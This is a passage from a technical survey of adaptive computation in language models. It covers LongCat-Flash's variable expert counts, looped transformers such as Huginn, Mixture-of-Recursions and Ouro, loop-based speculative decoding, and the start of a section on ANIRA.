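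## LongCat-Flash: variable expert counts in a 560-billion-parameter model

Two papers from 2024, *MoE++* and *AdaMoE*, vary the number of experts each token uses while keeping the number of slots fixed. They add free experts, which do no computation, to the router's choices. If a layer has 12 slots and a token fills 4 of them with free experts, only 8 real experts run. *MoE++* tried several kinds of free experts, including zero experts, which output nothing, and copy experts, which return their input (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, 2026). *AdaMoE* added free experts during fine-tuning.

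Suppose a layer has four real experts, two free ones and three slots:

| | Scores of real experts | Scores of free experts | What fills the slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05 | 3 real |
| Token B | 0.30, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 | 0.25, 0.20 | 1 real, 2 free |

This router always picks three experts per token, so the arrays that record its choices stay the same size and only the amount of computation that follows varies. With a top-p router, the number of experts picked also varies from token to token.

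### Routing in LongCat-Flash

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used free experts on a much larger scale in LongCat-Flash, a language model with 560 billion parameters. The Meituan LongCat Team (2025) describes it in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*. Each of its 28 layers has 512 real experts, 256 free ones and 12 slots. The output of the mixture-of-experts part is

MoE(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₇₆₈E₇₆₈(x)

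Eᵢ is a feed-forward network for the first 512 experts. The other 256 are copy experts, also called identity experts, for which Eᵢ(x) = x. The weight gᵢ equals the router's softmax probability R(x)ᵢ if R(x)ᵢ + bᵢ is among the 12 highest values, and zero otherwise. The bias bᵢ therefore affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight they get.

An identity expert requires no computation but still changes the output. With zero biases, token B above would get 0.30·E₁(x) + 0.45·x. Kilian and colleagues object to copy experts for this reason. They estimate that if a share ρ of the chosen experts is real, the output is about (1 − ρ)x + ρy, where y is the output of an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer. The copied input dilutes the real experts' output, and the model can no longer reproduce y. Kilian and colleagues instead use zero experts and rescale the real experts' weights to sum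 to one.

### Holding the average at eight

Meituan found that without a constraint, the model underuses its identity experts, which do no computation. The likely reason is that the prediction loss does not penalize computation. Training can improve real experts but not identity experts, which have no weights, so the router can lower the loss more by choosing real ones. Graves's recurrent networks needed a ponder cost for a similar reason.

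LongCat-Flash controls the number of real experts through the biases. After each training step, the bias of real expert i changes by

Δbᵢ = μ × (Kₑ/(K·N) − Tᵢ/(K·T))

Here K = 12 is the number of slots, Kₑ = 8 is the intended average number of real experts, and N = 512 is the number of real experts in the layer. T is the number of tokens in the batch, Tᵢ is the number routed to expert i, and μ sets the size of the correction. The free experts' biases never change.

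The target, 8/(12 × 512), equals 1/768, the share of slots each expert would fill if all 768 were equally popular. In a batch of 6.4 million tokens, which has 76.8 million slots, that is 100,000 tokens per expert. If an expert received 120,000, its bias would change by

μ × (0.001302 − 0.001563) = −0.00026μ

so it would win slightly fewer tokens in the next batch. An expert that received 90,000 would gain 0.00013μ.

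The same rule controls the average number of real experts used per token. If that average were 9, real experts would receive an average of 112,500 tokens each, and their biases would fall by an average of 0.00016μ. The free experts' biases would not change, so free experts would fill more slots. Once every real expert reaches its target, real experts fill an average of 8 slots per token and free experts fill the other 4. No gradient passes through the biases, so this control does not add a competing term to the training loss.

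Meituan describes the rule as a PID controller, a standard engineering device that can respond to the current error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral) and the change in error (derivative). The published formula has only the integral part. *ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a layer without free experts, and the algebra is the same for a layer with them. If eᵢ is the expert's shortfall as a fraction of its target, then Δbᵢ = μeᵢ/768. For the expert with 20% too many tokens, eᵢ is −0.2, so Δbᵢ is again −0.00026μ.

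The bias is the sum of all past corrections, so it keeps changing as long as an expert stays above or below its target. This suits a budget because the goal is for the average to settle at eight, not just close to it. After about 20 billion training tokens, the average in every layer stayed within 1% of eight.

*ID Balancing* also tested the integral rule against DeepSeek's earlier rule, which moves each bias by a fixed step regardless of the error's size. In a model that picks 3 of 768 experts, the busiest expert at the worst moment of training received about 212 times the average load with fixed steps and 16 times with the integral rule. Adding a derivative term, which responds when an imbalance grows, reduced overload early in training but made little difference later. None of these models had free experts, so the tests support using the rule to balance load but not to control a budget.

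### Balancing groups of chips

The bias rule balances the experts over a whole training batch, but a single sequence can still send most of its tokens to experts on a few chips. LongCat-Flash therefore adds a loss over groups of experts:

L = α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_D P_D + f_free P_free)

The 512 real experts form D equal groups, and all the free experts form one more. P is the total router probability that a group receives, averaged over tokens. The factor f measures how often the router sends tokens to the group, relative to the group's intended share. If the router sends too many tokens in a small batch to one group of real experts, that group's f rises, and training lowers its probabilities.

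The free group needs its own scaling because it should fill 4 of the 12 slots, while the D real groups share the other 8. Scaling all the groups the same way would push the layer towards a different ratio of real to free experts and work against the bias rule.

This loss does send gradients to the router. If they are too strong, the weight vectors for different experts become similar, and the router chooses experts without regard to the token. Meituan recommends choosing α so that the balancing gradient stays below a tenth of the language-modelling gradient, both measured with respect to the router's average probabilities.

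### How much the computation varies

Meituan reports that LongCat-Flash uses 18.6 to 31.3 billion parameters per token, averaging about 27 billion. This range seems to be what the design allows rather than what the team observed. If each real expert has the usual three matrices, each of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, it has about 37.7 million parameters, so running one more real expert in all 28 layers adds about 1.06 billion.

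| Real experts in every layer | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6 billion |
| 8 | 27.1 billion |
| 12 | 31.3 billion |

A token would reach the lower limit only if the router sent it exclusively to zero-computation experts in all 28 layers. Even then, it would activate 69% of the average number of parameters, because attention and the ordinary feed-forward networks always run.

The standard deviation of the number of real experts per token grew to about 3 during training. If each slot went to a real expert with probability two thirds, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be only 1.6. The router therefore treats tokens systematically differently, filling most slots with real experts for some tokens and few for others.

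This changes a token's total computation more if the same tokens get extra experts in every layer. A token that ran three extra experts in all 28 layers would use 3.2 billion more parameters than average, or 12%. If the number of experts a token ran in one layer were unrelated to the number in other layers, most of the differences would cancel, and the standard deviation of the total would be about 0.6 billion parameters, or 2%.

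### Comparisons at equal computation

Meituan tested variable expert counts on two smaller models. One always ran 8 experts and used 6 billion parameters per token. The other had 12 slots, averaged 8 real experts and used 4.2 to 7.0 billion parameters per token. The variable model had consistently lower validation loss. Both models ran the same number of real experts on average, so the benefit, as with Mixture-of-Depths, is better quality for the same computation.

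The comparison does not isolate the benefit of giving extra experts to particular tokens, because the variable model could also combine up to 12 experts on one token and its identity experts added a scaled copy of the input. Like the top-p experiments, the comparison lacked a control with randomly assigned expert counts.

Kilian and colleagues removed the identity path by using zero experts. They trained models on images and text, starting from ordinary Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Their router computes a single score for "no expert" and ranks many copies of it alongside the real experts' scores. A real expert runs only if its score is higher than the "no expert" score and among the top k. A balancing loss encourages equal use of all the real experts and copies, so with 64 real experts, the target is to leave half the slots free with 64 copies and three quarters free with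 192.

In principle, this design can do no worse than a fixed number of experts. A router with four slots and an intended average of two real experts could always choose two real and two free, which gives the same output as ordinary top-2 routing. Training loss fell steadily as the share of free slots rose, but scores on ten benchmarks peaked when about half the slots were free. With eight slots and three quarters of them free, scores fell below the fixed-count model's. LongCat-Flash, with a third of its slots free, is at the edge of the range that worked best, although it is a far larger model and processes only text.

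A longer run, on 209 billion tokens, compared a model that always ran four experts with one that had eight slots and an intended average of four real experts.

| Benchmarks | Always 4 experts | 0 to 8 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at objects | 75.7 | 76.4 |
| Reading text and charts | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 69.8 | 71.9 |
| General | 70.6 | 71.2 |

The variable model scored higher on 19 of 23 individual benchmarks. The gains are small but come from many tests.

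Image tokens lost the most computation. They made up 74% of all tokens and, with a fixed number of experts, received 74% of expert computation. In the model with the most free slots, their share of computation fell to 36%. The way computation was distributed across the same image also changed with the question. This is better evidence of useful allocation than a fixed preference for text would be, because which part of an image matters depends on the question.

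The balancing loss may have controlled the budget less tightly than LongCat-Flash's biases do. In the model with the most free slots, real experts filled 4% of the 12 slots for image tokens and 19% for text tokens. Given the mix of tokens, that averages about one real expert per token, although the setting aimed for two. If so, the models compared at that setting did not use equal computation, and running too few experts could explain part of the drop in benchmark scores.

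The two designs also differ in how they learn the number of experts to use. Kilian and colleagues rescale the real experts' weights to sum to one, so the "no expert" score has no effect on the output once the router has chosen, and the prediction loss gives that score no direct gradient. In LongCat-Flash, the score of a chosen identity expert scales the copy of the input that the expert adds to the output, so the score receives a direct gradient from the prediction loss.

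### Which tokens get more experts

LongCat-Flash used more real experts on English text than on Chinese or mathematical text. In the first layer, function words, numbers and punctuation consistently got fewer real experts than other tokens. This pattern was weaker in the last layer. In a Chinese example, tokens just before punctuation marks tended to get fewer real experts in that layer. Meituan suggests that early layers allocate experts by the meaning of the token itself, and later layers by how hard the next token is to predict.

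The first-layer pattern fits the amount of content in a token better than its difficulty. "The" gets few experts and carries little meaning, but the word after it is often hard to predict. Digits also get few experts, although a wrong digit ruins a calculation. LongCat-Flash treats every digit as a separate token, which may explain why mathematical text has a low average number of experts per token. *ProbMoE* likewise gave the fewest experts to grade-school maths.

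The preference for English could come from the training data. If English text is common in that data, more of the 512 experts may specialise in it, and more of them would outscore the free experts on an English token. Chinese text would then get fewer experts even if it were no easier.

The last layer gives some support to Meituan's suggestion. When a clause is clearly complete, the punctuation mark after it is easy to predict, so it makes sense to use less computation on the token before the mark. But this evidence comes from a few highlighted passages and does not include the loss on each token or how much that loss would rise with fewer experts.

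### A steady average and an uneven load

Meituan's 1% figure describes an average over large training batches. A batch during text generation may contain only 64 tokens, one from each of 64 sequences. If these tokens were unrelated, the average number of real experts per token would usually be within about 0.4 of eight. But tokens in a batch are often alike, for instance when many users are writing English prose, so the average can stray further. If all 64 tokens filled their 12 slots with real experts in the same layer, that layer would run 768 expert computations, compared with 512 in a model that always uses eight experts per token.

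The average computation per token can also drift after training, because the bias rule sets it for the training data. LongCat-Flash's averages already differ between benchmarks. *ID Balancing* measured a related effect by freezing the biases of a model that picks 8 of 256 experts and continuing to train it on new data. The busiest expert then received more than three times the average load. That model's total computation could not change because every token still used eight experts, but in a model with free experts, a change in the data could also change the total.

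Even a batch with an average amount of work can overload one chip if its tokens choose experts on the same chip. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes this problem in SGLang, a program for serving language models, and introduces two methods that spread the work more evenly as SGLang sends tokens to chips.

The published speed of LongCat-Flash does not show how much time the zero-computation experts save. Meituan reports over 100 tokens per second on Nvidia's H800 chips, at $0.70 per million output tokens. It credits much of the efficiency to a separate shortcut that lets an ordinary feed-forward network run while tokens travel between chips. Meituan calculates that this shortcut nearly halves the theoretical time per token compared with models such as DeepSeek-V3. The model also uses speculative decoding and accepts over 90% of the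 drafted tokens.

### LongCat-2.0 and other large models

Meituan kept free experts in LongCat-2.0, which it released in June 2026. According to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* on the Chinese news site DoNews, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 33 to 56 billion of them per token, with an average of about 48 billion. The average is about two thirds of the way up the range, as it would be if real experts still filled two thirds of the slots. By these figures every token uses at least 33 billion parameters, which contradicts the article's claim that simple tokens use no computation.

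LongCat-2.0's serving software handles zero-computation experts as part of the communication between chips, so it doesn't send tokens to them or run any computation for them. Without this step, a system could spend time sending tokens to experts that do nothing.

Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives the same average but does not mention free experts. The released model does contain them, according to pipenetwork's *LongCat-2.0-2bit*, a third-party compressed version that lists "identity experts" among its parts.

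LongCat-2.5 followed on 2 November 2026, with stronger coding and image understanding, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026). It also has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion per token, according to TMTPost's *美团LongCat-2.5开源*. The matching figures suggest that Meituan kept the design, but a model with a fixed number of experts could have the same average.

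Other developers have mostly kept the number of experts fixed. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses ordinary top-k routing when it generates text, with its learned biases frozen. Alibaba's Qwen team also used a fixed number in its experiments for *ID Balancing*, with up to 69.9 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B runs 4 of 128 experts for every token. In a survey of mixture-of-experts designs, Li treats larger models with more and smaller experts as the main trend, and variable computation as a secondary option that developers can add.

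## Mixture-of-Recursions and Ouro: repeating layers a learned number of times

LongCat-Flash varies how many experts a token uses, but every token passes through each layer once. In a looped transformer, a token can go through the same group of layers several times, so depth can vary without changing the number of weights. The Universal Transformer did this with small models in 2018, and looped language models with billions of parameters followed in 2025.

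### Opening layers, a repeated core and closing layers

Looped models usually have ordinary layers at both ends of the repeated group. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind called Huginn. It has two opening layers, a core of four layers and two closing layers. Each run through the core is a loop. For a text x and r loops, the model computes

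- e = opening(x)
- s₀ = random numbers
- sᵢ = core(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r
- prediction = closing(sᵣ)

With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight layers.

The core receives e again in every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which uses the data at every step. Because the starting state is random, the core learns to reach the same result wherever it begins.

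Sharing weights across loops makes variable depth easier in several ways. The closing layers always read the output of the same core, so they can learn to make a prediction after any number of loops. Missing cache entries matter less than in CALM. The same matrices produce the keys in every loop, so a later token can attend to an earlier token's last cached entry even if the two are at different depths. Sequences at different depths can also share a batch.

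Looping slows generation and uses more memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop runs every token through the whole block again, and that a standard KV cache stores separate entries for every layer in every loop. At 32 loops, Huginn's cache would be as large as that of a 132-layer model of the same width.

### Huginn: a loop count chosen at run time

During training, Huginn used a random number of loops for each small batch, averaging about 32. Most draws were below the average, and a few were far above it. Gradients flowed through only the last eight loops, so memory use did not grow with the number of loops.

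Two earlier attempts at the full-scale run failed. In one, the model produced the same hidden state for every token. In the other, it learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted no better than one. Different normalisation and a lower learning rate solved both problems.

An operator can set the number of loops when the model runs:

| Loops | SciQ (science facts) | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU (exam questions) |
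|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 66.1% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 31.4% |

Accuracy levelled off first on SciQ, which mostly requires recall. On GSM8K, it rose from zero with one loop to 34.8% with 32. The useful number of loops also depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 loops with one example, and 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

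These gains require a lot of computation. Huginn roughly matched OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters, but Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model. They also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, that model scored 1.8% on GSM8K and Huginn scored 9.0%. Huginn ran the core up to dozens of times, so the comparison shows that more computation helps but gives little evidence about whether looping is the best way to use it.

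Huginn can also stop looping at a different point for each token, without being trained to do so. Geiping and colleagues compared the predictions after successive loops and stopped when the difference (the KL divergence) fell below 0.0005. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the score was 5.56 with this rule and 5.63 without it. Tokens in answers to high-school maths questions stopped earliest, and those in answers about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average. Yet GSM8K, a maths test, was among the tests that gained most from extra loops. A maths answer may contain many predictable tokens and a few that need many loops, so the average would still be low.

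*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that extra loops did not replace written-out reasoning in Huginn. When told to answer GSM8K questions without showing its steps, the model stayed well below the 24.9% accuracy it reached with written steps, however many loops it ran.

### Mixture-of-Recursions: a router sets the depth

Huginn did not learn when to stop looping. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained a router together with the model to set each token's number of loops. Its models keep separate first and last layers, and the layers between them share weights. The paper tested two routing rules.

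Under expert-choice routing, each loop selects its own tokens, as a Mixture-of-Depths layer does. A router gives every remaining token a score g, and the highest-scoring tokens go through the shared layers f:

h_next = h + g · f(h)

Tokens that are not selected leave the loop for good. With a maximum of three loops, all tokens take the first, two thirds take the second and one third take the third, for an average of two. The load is therefore fixed, but the rule has the same causality problem as Mixture-of-Depths. A similar auxiliary loss solved it well by pushing the scores of selected tokens close to 1 and those of the others close to 0, so a simple threshold could separate them.

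Under token-choice routing, the router assigns each token one, two or three loops at the start, independently of the other tokens, so it may send most of them to the same depth. Bae and colleagues added a loss to encourage equal numbers at each depth, but the loads often stayed uneven for nearly half of training. Balancing also affects compute here, unlike in a mixture-of-experts layer, where all experts use the same amount. Equal numbers at each depth fix the average at two loops and the share of "hard" tokens at one third, whatever the text.

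Bae and colleagues also compared two ways to handle the cache. The table shows the resources each uses with three loops, relative to an ordinary transformer of the same depth, for a loop that processes k of n tokens.

| | Each loop caches its own tokens | All loops reuse the first loop's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Cache data read | 2/3 | All |
| Attention arithmetic in the loop | (k/n)² | k/n |

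When each loop has its own cache, a token attends only to tokens that reached the same loop. Reusing the first loop's cache in later loops lets a token attend to every earlier token and uses the least memory, but the chip must read the whole cache in every loop.

The main experiment used the same amount of training computation for each model. The parameter counts exclude the vocabulary, and accuracy is averaged over six tests.

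| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 315 million | 20 billion | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Always 2 loops | 167 million | 20 billion | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| Always 3 loops | 118 million | 20 billion | 2.847 | 41.5% |
| Expert choice, up to 2 | 167 million | 27 billion | 2.751 | 43.1% |
| Expert choice, up to 3 | 118 million | 30 billion | 2.793 | 42.6% |
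| Expert choice, up to 4 | 98 million | 30 billion | 2.820 | 41.6% |
| Expert choice, up to 3, first loop's cache | 118 million | 31 billion | 2.798 | 41.9% |
| Token choice, up to 3 | 118 million | 30 billion | 2.916 | 40.0% |

Only the two-loop version had a lower loss than the ordinary model. The versions with three and four loops came close with about a third of the parameters. Token-choice routing did worse than giving every token three loops, even though it trained on 50% more text, so a poor router can be worse than no router.

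Only part of the advantage of expert choice comes from the extra text. When both two-loop models trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss was 2.775 with routing and 2.808 with two loops for every token. The routed model also used 25% less computation, and its training took 19% less time than the ordinary model's. The comparison did not include a version that picked tokens at random, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing tokens well from other effects of routing, such as scaling the update by g.

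In larger models of up to 1.7 billion parameters before sharing, three-loop versions matched or beat ordinary ones from 360 million parameters upward, most clearly at small and medium compute budgets. But all the budgets were very small for the larger models. The largest would allow only about four billion training tokens at 1.7 billion parameters, if we scale from the first row of the table. With so little training text, a method that can process more of it for the same computation has a large advantage.

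Mixture-of-Recursions also generated text 2.06 times as fast as the ordinary model, at slightly lower quality, when run with up to four loops and the largest batches that memory allowed. The system filled each freed slot immediately with another sequence, and the smaller cache allowed larger batches.

Bae and colleagues' only evidence that depth follows difficulty is one highlighted passage. "People" and "Drugs" took three loops, "and" and the newline took two, and words they describe as moderately important took one. They conclude that depth reflects the meaning a token carries, but if so, "and" should have taken the fewest loops.

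### Ouro: weighting every depth during training

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes Ouro, a pair of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that researchers at ByteDance and several universities trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro loops through its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers up to four times. After each loop, a small gate outputs a probability of stopping. These probabilities combine into an overall probability pₜ of stopping at loop t, as in PonderNet. At inference, a token stops once the sum of pₜ over the loops so far reaches a threshold q.

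With prediction loss alone, the gate tends to collapse to the last loop. Later loops usually have a lower loss, so the gate moves probability towards them, which gives them more training and lowers their loss further. Ouro's first training stage counters this with an entropy term:

L = Σ pₜℓₜ − β · H(p)

Here ℓₜ is the loss after loop t, and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities. If the gate could predict the losses exactly, L would be lowest with pₜ proportional to exp(−ℓₜ/β). Suppose a token's losses after four loops are 2.60, 2.40, 2.32 and 2.30:

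| β | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Stops, with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 16% | 37% | 45% | After loop 3 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 7% | 37% | 55% | After loop 4 |

Ouro's training used β = 0.1 at first and 0.05 later. The entropy term keeps several depths in use, but it does not penalize computation. In the example, the fourth loop receives the most probability even though it lowers the loss by only 0.02.

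A second stage introduces a price. It freezes the language model and trains only the gate, using the amount I by which the latest loop lowered the loss on a token (or zero if the loss rose). The target probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and an improvement of 0.005 gives 0.5. Of the methods so far, this comes closest to the definition of difficulty as the loss that more computation removes. The match is indirect, because the target depends on how much the latest loop helped, not on how much the next one would. A token that gains nothing in one loop but a lot in the next would therefore get the wrong target. The target w also never falls below 0.44, because the improvement I is never negative, so even a useless loop trains the gate to stop with a probability of only 56%.

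On MMLU, at an average of 2.5 loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored about 64% after the first stage of gate training and about 66% after the second. Running every question for two loops gave 60.4%, and three loops gave 66.7%, so the expected score from giving two loops to a random half of the questions and three to the rest is 63.6%. By that standard, the gate learned almost nothing in the first stage about which questions need more depth, and the second stage added roughly two points. Stopping when the hidden state changed little, which needs no gate, scored within one or two points of the trained gate.

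### Accuracy at each loop count

The Ouro paper also runs the models for more loops than the four used in training. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level math and science problems, and the models' reasoning versions write long solutions before answering.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B reasoning | OlympiadBench, 2.6B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
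| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

The fourth loop raises scores by a point or less, and further loops mostly lower them. The larger reasoning model lost almost half its accuracy at eight loops, perhaps because small errors build up over a long solution. But harmful answers kept getting rarer with more loops, even beyond the fourth.

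*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compared eight looped models and found that the effect of adding loops depends on the design. Models that only carry their state forward, as Ouro does, predicted text best within their trained depth, while those that also read the input again in every loop, as Huginn does, levelled off or kept improving.

With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, though it did worse on MMLU (67.4% against 73.2%). It saves memory by storing about a third as many weights as Qwen3-4B. But it does more computation per token, because four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much as one pass through an ordinary model with over five billion.

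Controlled experiments suggest that extra loops improve multi-step calculation but don't increase how many facts a model can store. Small models stored about two bits of facts per parameter with or without looping. On nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, three layers scored 11% when used once and 92% when looped four times, while twelve separate layers scored 35%.

### Why many models fix the number of loops in training

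Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, replaced most or all of the ordinary attention in looped models with cheaper kinds whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. One version matched an ordinary looped transformer's average accuracy (59.3%) and generated text 5.7 times as fast with 8,000 tokens of context. All their models ran four loops for every token. An appendix gives three reasons for not using Adaptive Computation Time:

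- The gradients of the ponder cost and the prediction loss interact, and the average number of loops can suddenly shift during training.
- A small change in the weight of the ponder cost can make every token stop after one loop or run to the maximum.
- Tokens in a batch stop at different times, so the system must either wait for the slowest, which cancels the saving, or use specialised software.

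Deng and colleagues write that the Ouro team reported the same instabilities and that they reproduced these in their own early experiments. But the Ouro paper, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describes a different problem, in which training with eight loops caused spikes in the loss. The Ouro team attributed the spikes to gradients compounding over many loops and cut the maximum to four. The number of loops was also fixed during training, since every token ran all four and the gate only weighted their losses.

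Variable depth caused trouble again in reinforcement learning. The fast text-generation programs that the Ouro team used require every token to follow the same path, so the team generated text with all four loops and then computed the training loss as if tokens had stopped early, but this did not improve the model. Training with four loops throughout ran normally but did not improve the model either.

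### Learning which depths to train

A model can train at varying depths without choosing a depth for each token. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, studied the depth prior, the distribution from which training draws the number of loops for a whole batch. Their aim was to bring the hidden state close to a fixed point, a state z* that another loop leaves unchanged:

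z* = F(z*; x)

Once a token's state reaches a fixed point, the states from earlier loops are no longer needed, so the cache can keep only the keys and values from each token's last loop. In training, a token's second loop instead attends to the second-loop states of earlier tokens. If those states are already close to their final values, replacing them with the final ones makes little difference.

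The learned prior starts from Huginn's distribution and adjusts the probability of each depth between 1 and 64, raising it for depths at which the model predicts well. An entropy term keeps the range of depths wide, and a penalty holds the average at five loops. The table compares models with 1.6 billion parameters, one opening layer, a two-layer core and one closing layer. The looped models keep only the last loop's cache, which is a third the size of the full cache.

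| Depth in training | GSM8K | Average of seven other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 loops | 21.2% | 56.9% |
| Huginn's distribution | 47.6% | 59.3% |
| Learned, without the entropy term | 36.5% | 58.4% |
| Learned, with the entropy term | 47.9% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary model, 4 layers | 7.2% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary model, 12 layers | 48.8% | 61.5% |

Most of the benefit came from varying the depth, and learning the distribution added little. The model that was always trained with five loops scored 50.6% on GSM8K with its full cache, higher than any looped model in the table. The ordinary 12-layer model used about as much computation as the looped models and was more accurate than those in the table, but it had three times the weights and cache.

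Reported results differ on whether Ouro's loops can share a cache. When its developers kept only the last loop's entries while the model wrote its reply, GSM8K accuracy barely changed (78.85% against 78.92%). Huang and colleagues cite a test in which sharing the last loop's cache made Ouro's accuracy collapse, which they attribute to its states not approaching fixed points. That test may have also shared the cache while the model read the prompt. Ouro's developers found that each loop needed its own cache at that stage, because sharing one lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

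Tokens in Huginn settled after different numbers of loops, and the number correlated only weakly with a token's position in the text (0.14). A stopping rule could use this variation, but the learned prior doesn't, because it gives all tokens in a batch the same depth.

### Drafting with shallow loops

Several methods from late 2026 draft tokens with early loops and check them with the full number of loops, much as LayerSkip drafts with early layers. Looped models suit this well because an early loop already uses all the core's weights and, according to *WaveFront Decoding* (2026), the system can keep a draft's hidden state and continue from it during the check. *LoopSpec* (Cho, Cui and colleagues, September 2026) reports speedups of up to 6.83 times without extra training. Its method starts on the next token while the current one is still going through its later loops.

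*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) introduces Floodgates, which drafts a block of tokens in a single loop by filling blank slots placed after the latest token. Small added weights, active only during drafting, adapt the core to this task. The slots attend to the last loop's cache, which the previous check computed, so a shallow draft benefits from the full-depth processing of earlier text. The model then checks the block using all its loops. On models with 32 loops, Floodgates uses 24 further loops to improve the draft before the check.

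On one A100 chip, with a single sequence and greedy decoding, Floodgates made the best 4-loop model 5.1 times as fast on average and the best 32-loop model 7.5 times as fast. The output stays the same as in ordinary decoding. These two examples use competition maths problems:

| | Ouro 2.6B | Recurrent TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Loops to draft and check a block | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 24 + 32 = 57 |
| Tokens produced per block | 9.0 | 26.0 |
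| Loops for the same tokens without drafting | 36 | 832 |
| Speedup by counting loops | 7.2× | 14.6× |
| Measured speedup | 6.0× | 7.8× |

The measured speedup is lower because a loop over a block takes longer than a loop over one token, and each drafting loop also scores the vocabulary. The speedup is relative to a 32-loop model that is slow to begin with, so decoding it 7.5 times as fast does not make it 7.5 times as fast as an ordinary model of similar quality.

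When the model samples its words at random instead of always taking the most probable one, fewer drafts pass the check. In that setting, LoopSpec was faster than Floodgates on Recurrent TinyLlama, with speedups of 5.9 and 4.8 times on the same maths problems. Two other methods from November need no training. *Meet the Future Halfway* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average speedups of 3.75 to 7.97 times on six models. The method in *LoopSkim* (Xiao and Li, 2026) copies drafts from earlier text and checks them after every loop, replacing a wrong token before it reaches full depth. Its speedup averaged 1.73 times that of LoopSpec.

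Every token these methods keep has still gone through all the loops, and rejected drafts add to the arithmetic. In large batches, where arithmetic limits speed, Floodgates therefore checks only the drafts most likely to pass. At the largest batch that fit in memory, it produced up to 1.9 times as many tokens per second as the strongest competing method.

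## ANIRA: a test of whether computation follows difficulty

A looped model that varies its depth is supposed to give harder tokens more loops, but most of the evidence that it does so comes from a few highlighted passages. The true difficulty of a word in ordinary text is unknown. Benchmark scores can't show whether harder tokens get more loops, because two models can have the same accuracy and average depth while giving the extra loops to different tokens. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) therefore trained looped models, called ANIRA, on artificial tasks that require a known amount of work. They built the models for experiments, not to compete with other language models.

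### Choosing the depth before the loop or during it

An ANIRA model has an opening layer, a layer that can repeat up to 6 times (14 for arithmetic), and a closing layer. When a token stops, its vector stays fixed, and later tokens attend to its last keys and values, as in Huginn.

The early version, ANIRA-E, chooses a token's depth before the loop begins. A small network takes the opening layer's output and gives each possible depth a probability, and the trained model uses the most probable one. The stepwise version, ANIRA-O, computes a halting probability after every loop, as PonderNet does, and stops once the total probability of having stopped reaches 0.5. It can base its decision on results from inside the loop, which are not available to the early version. Moosa and colleagues therefore expected the early version to run more loops as a safety margin.

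Both versions have the same loss:

total loss = prediction loss + γ × average KL(q ‖ p), with p(d) proportional to b⁻ᵈ

Here q is a token's distribution over depths, and p is a fixed prior that favours shallow depths when b is above 1. Apart from a constant, the KL term equals

(log b) × expected depth − entropy of q

The first part penalizes each expected loop, and the second, an entropy term, lowers the loss when the model keeps several depths in use. For graph traversal, γ is 0.1 and b is 2, so one more loop on average adds about 0.07 to the loss. For the grammar task, b is 1, so the first part is zero and only the entropy term remains.

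### Tasks with a known amount of work

| Task | What the model does | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
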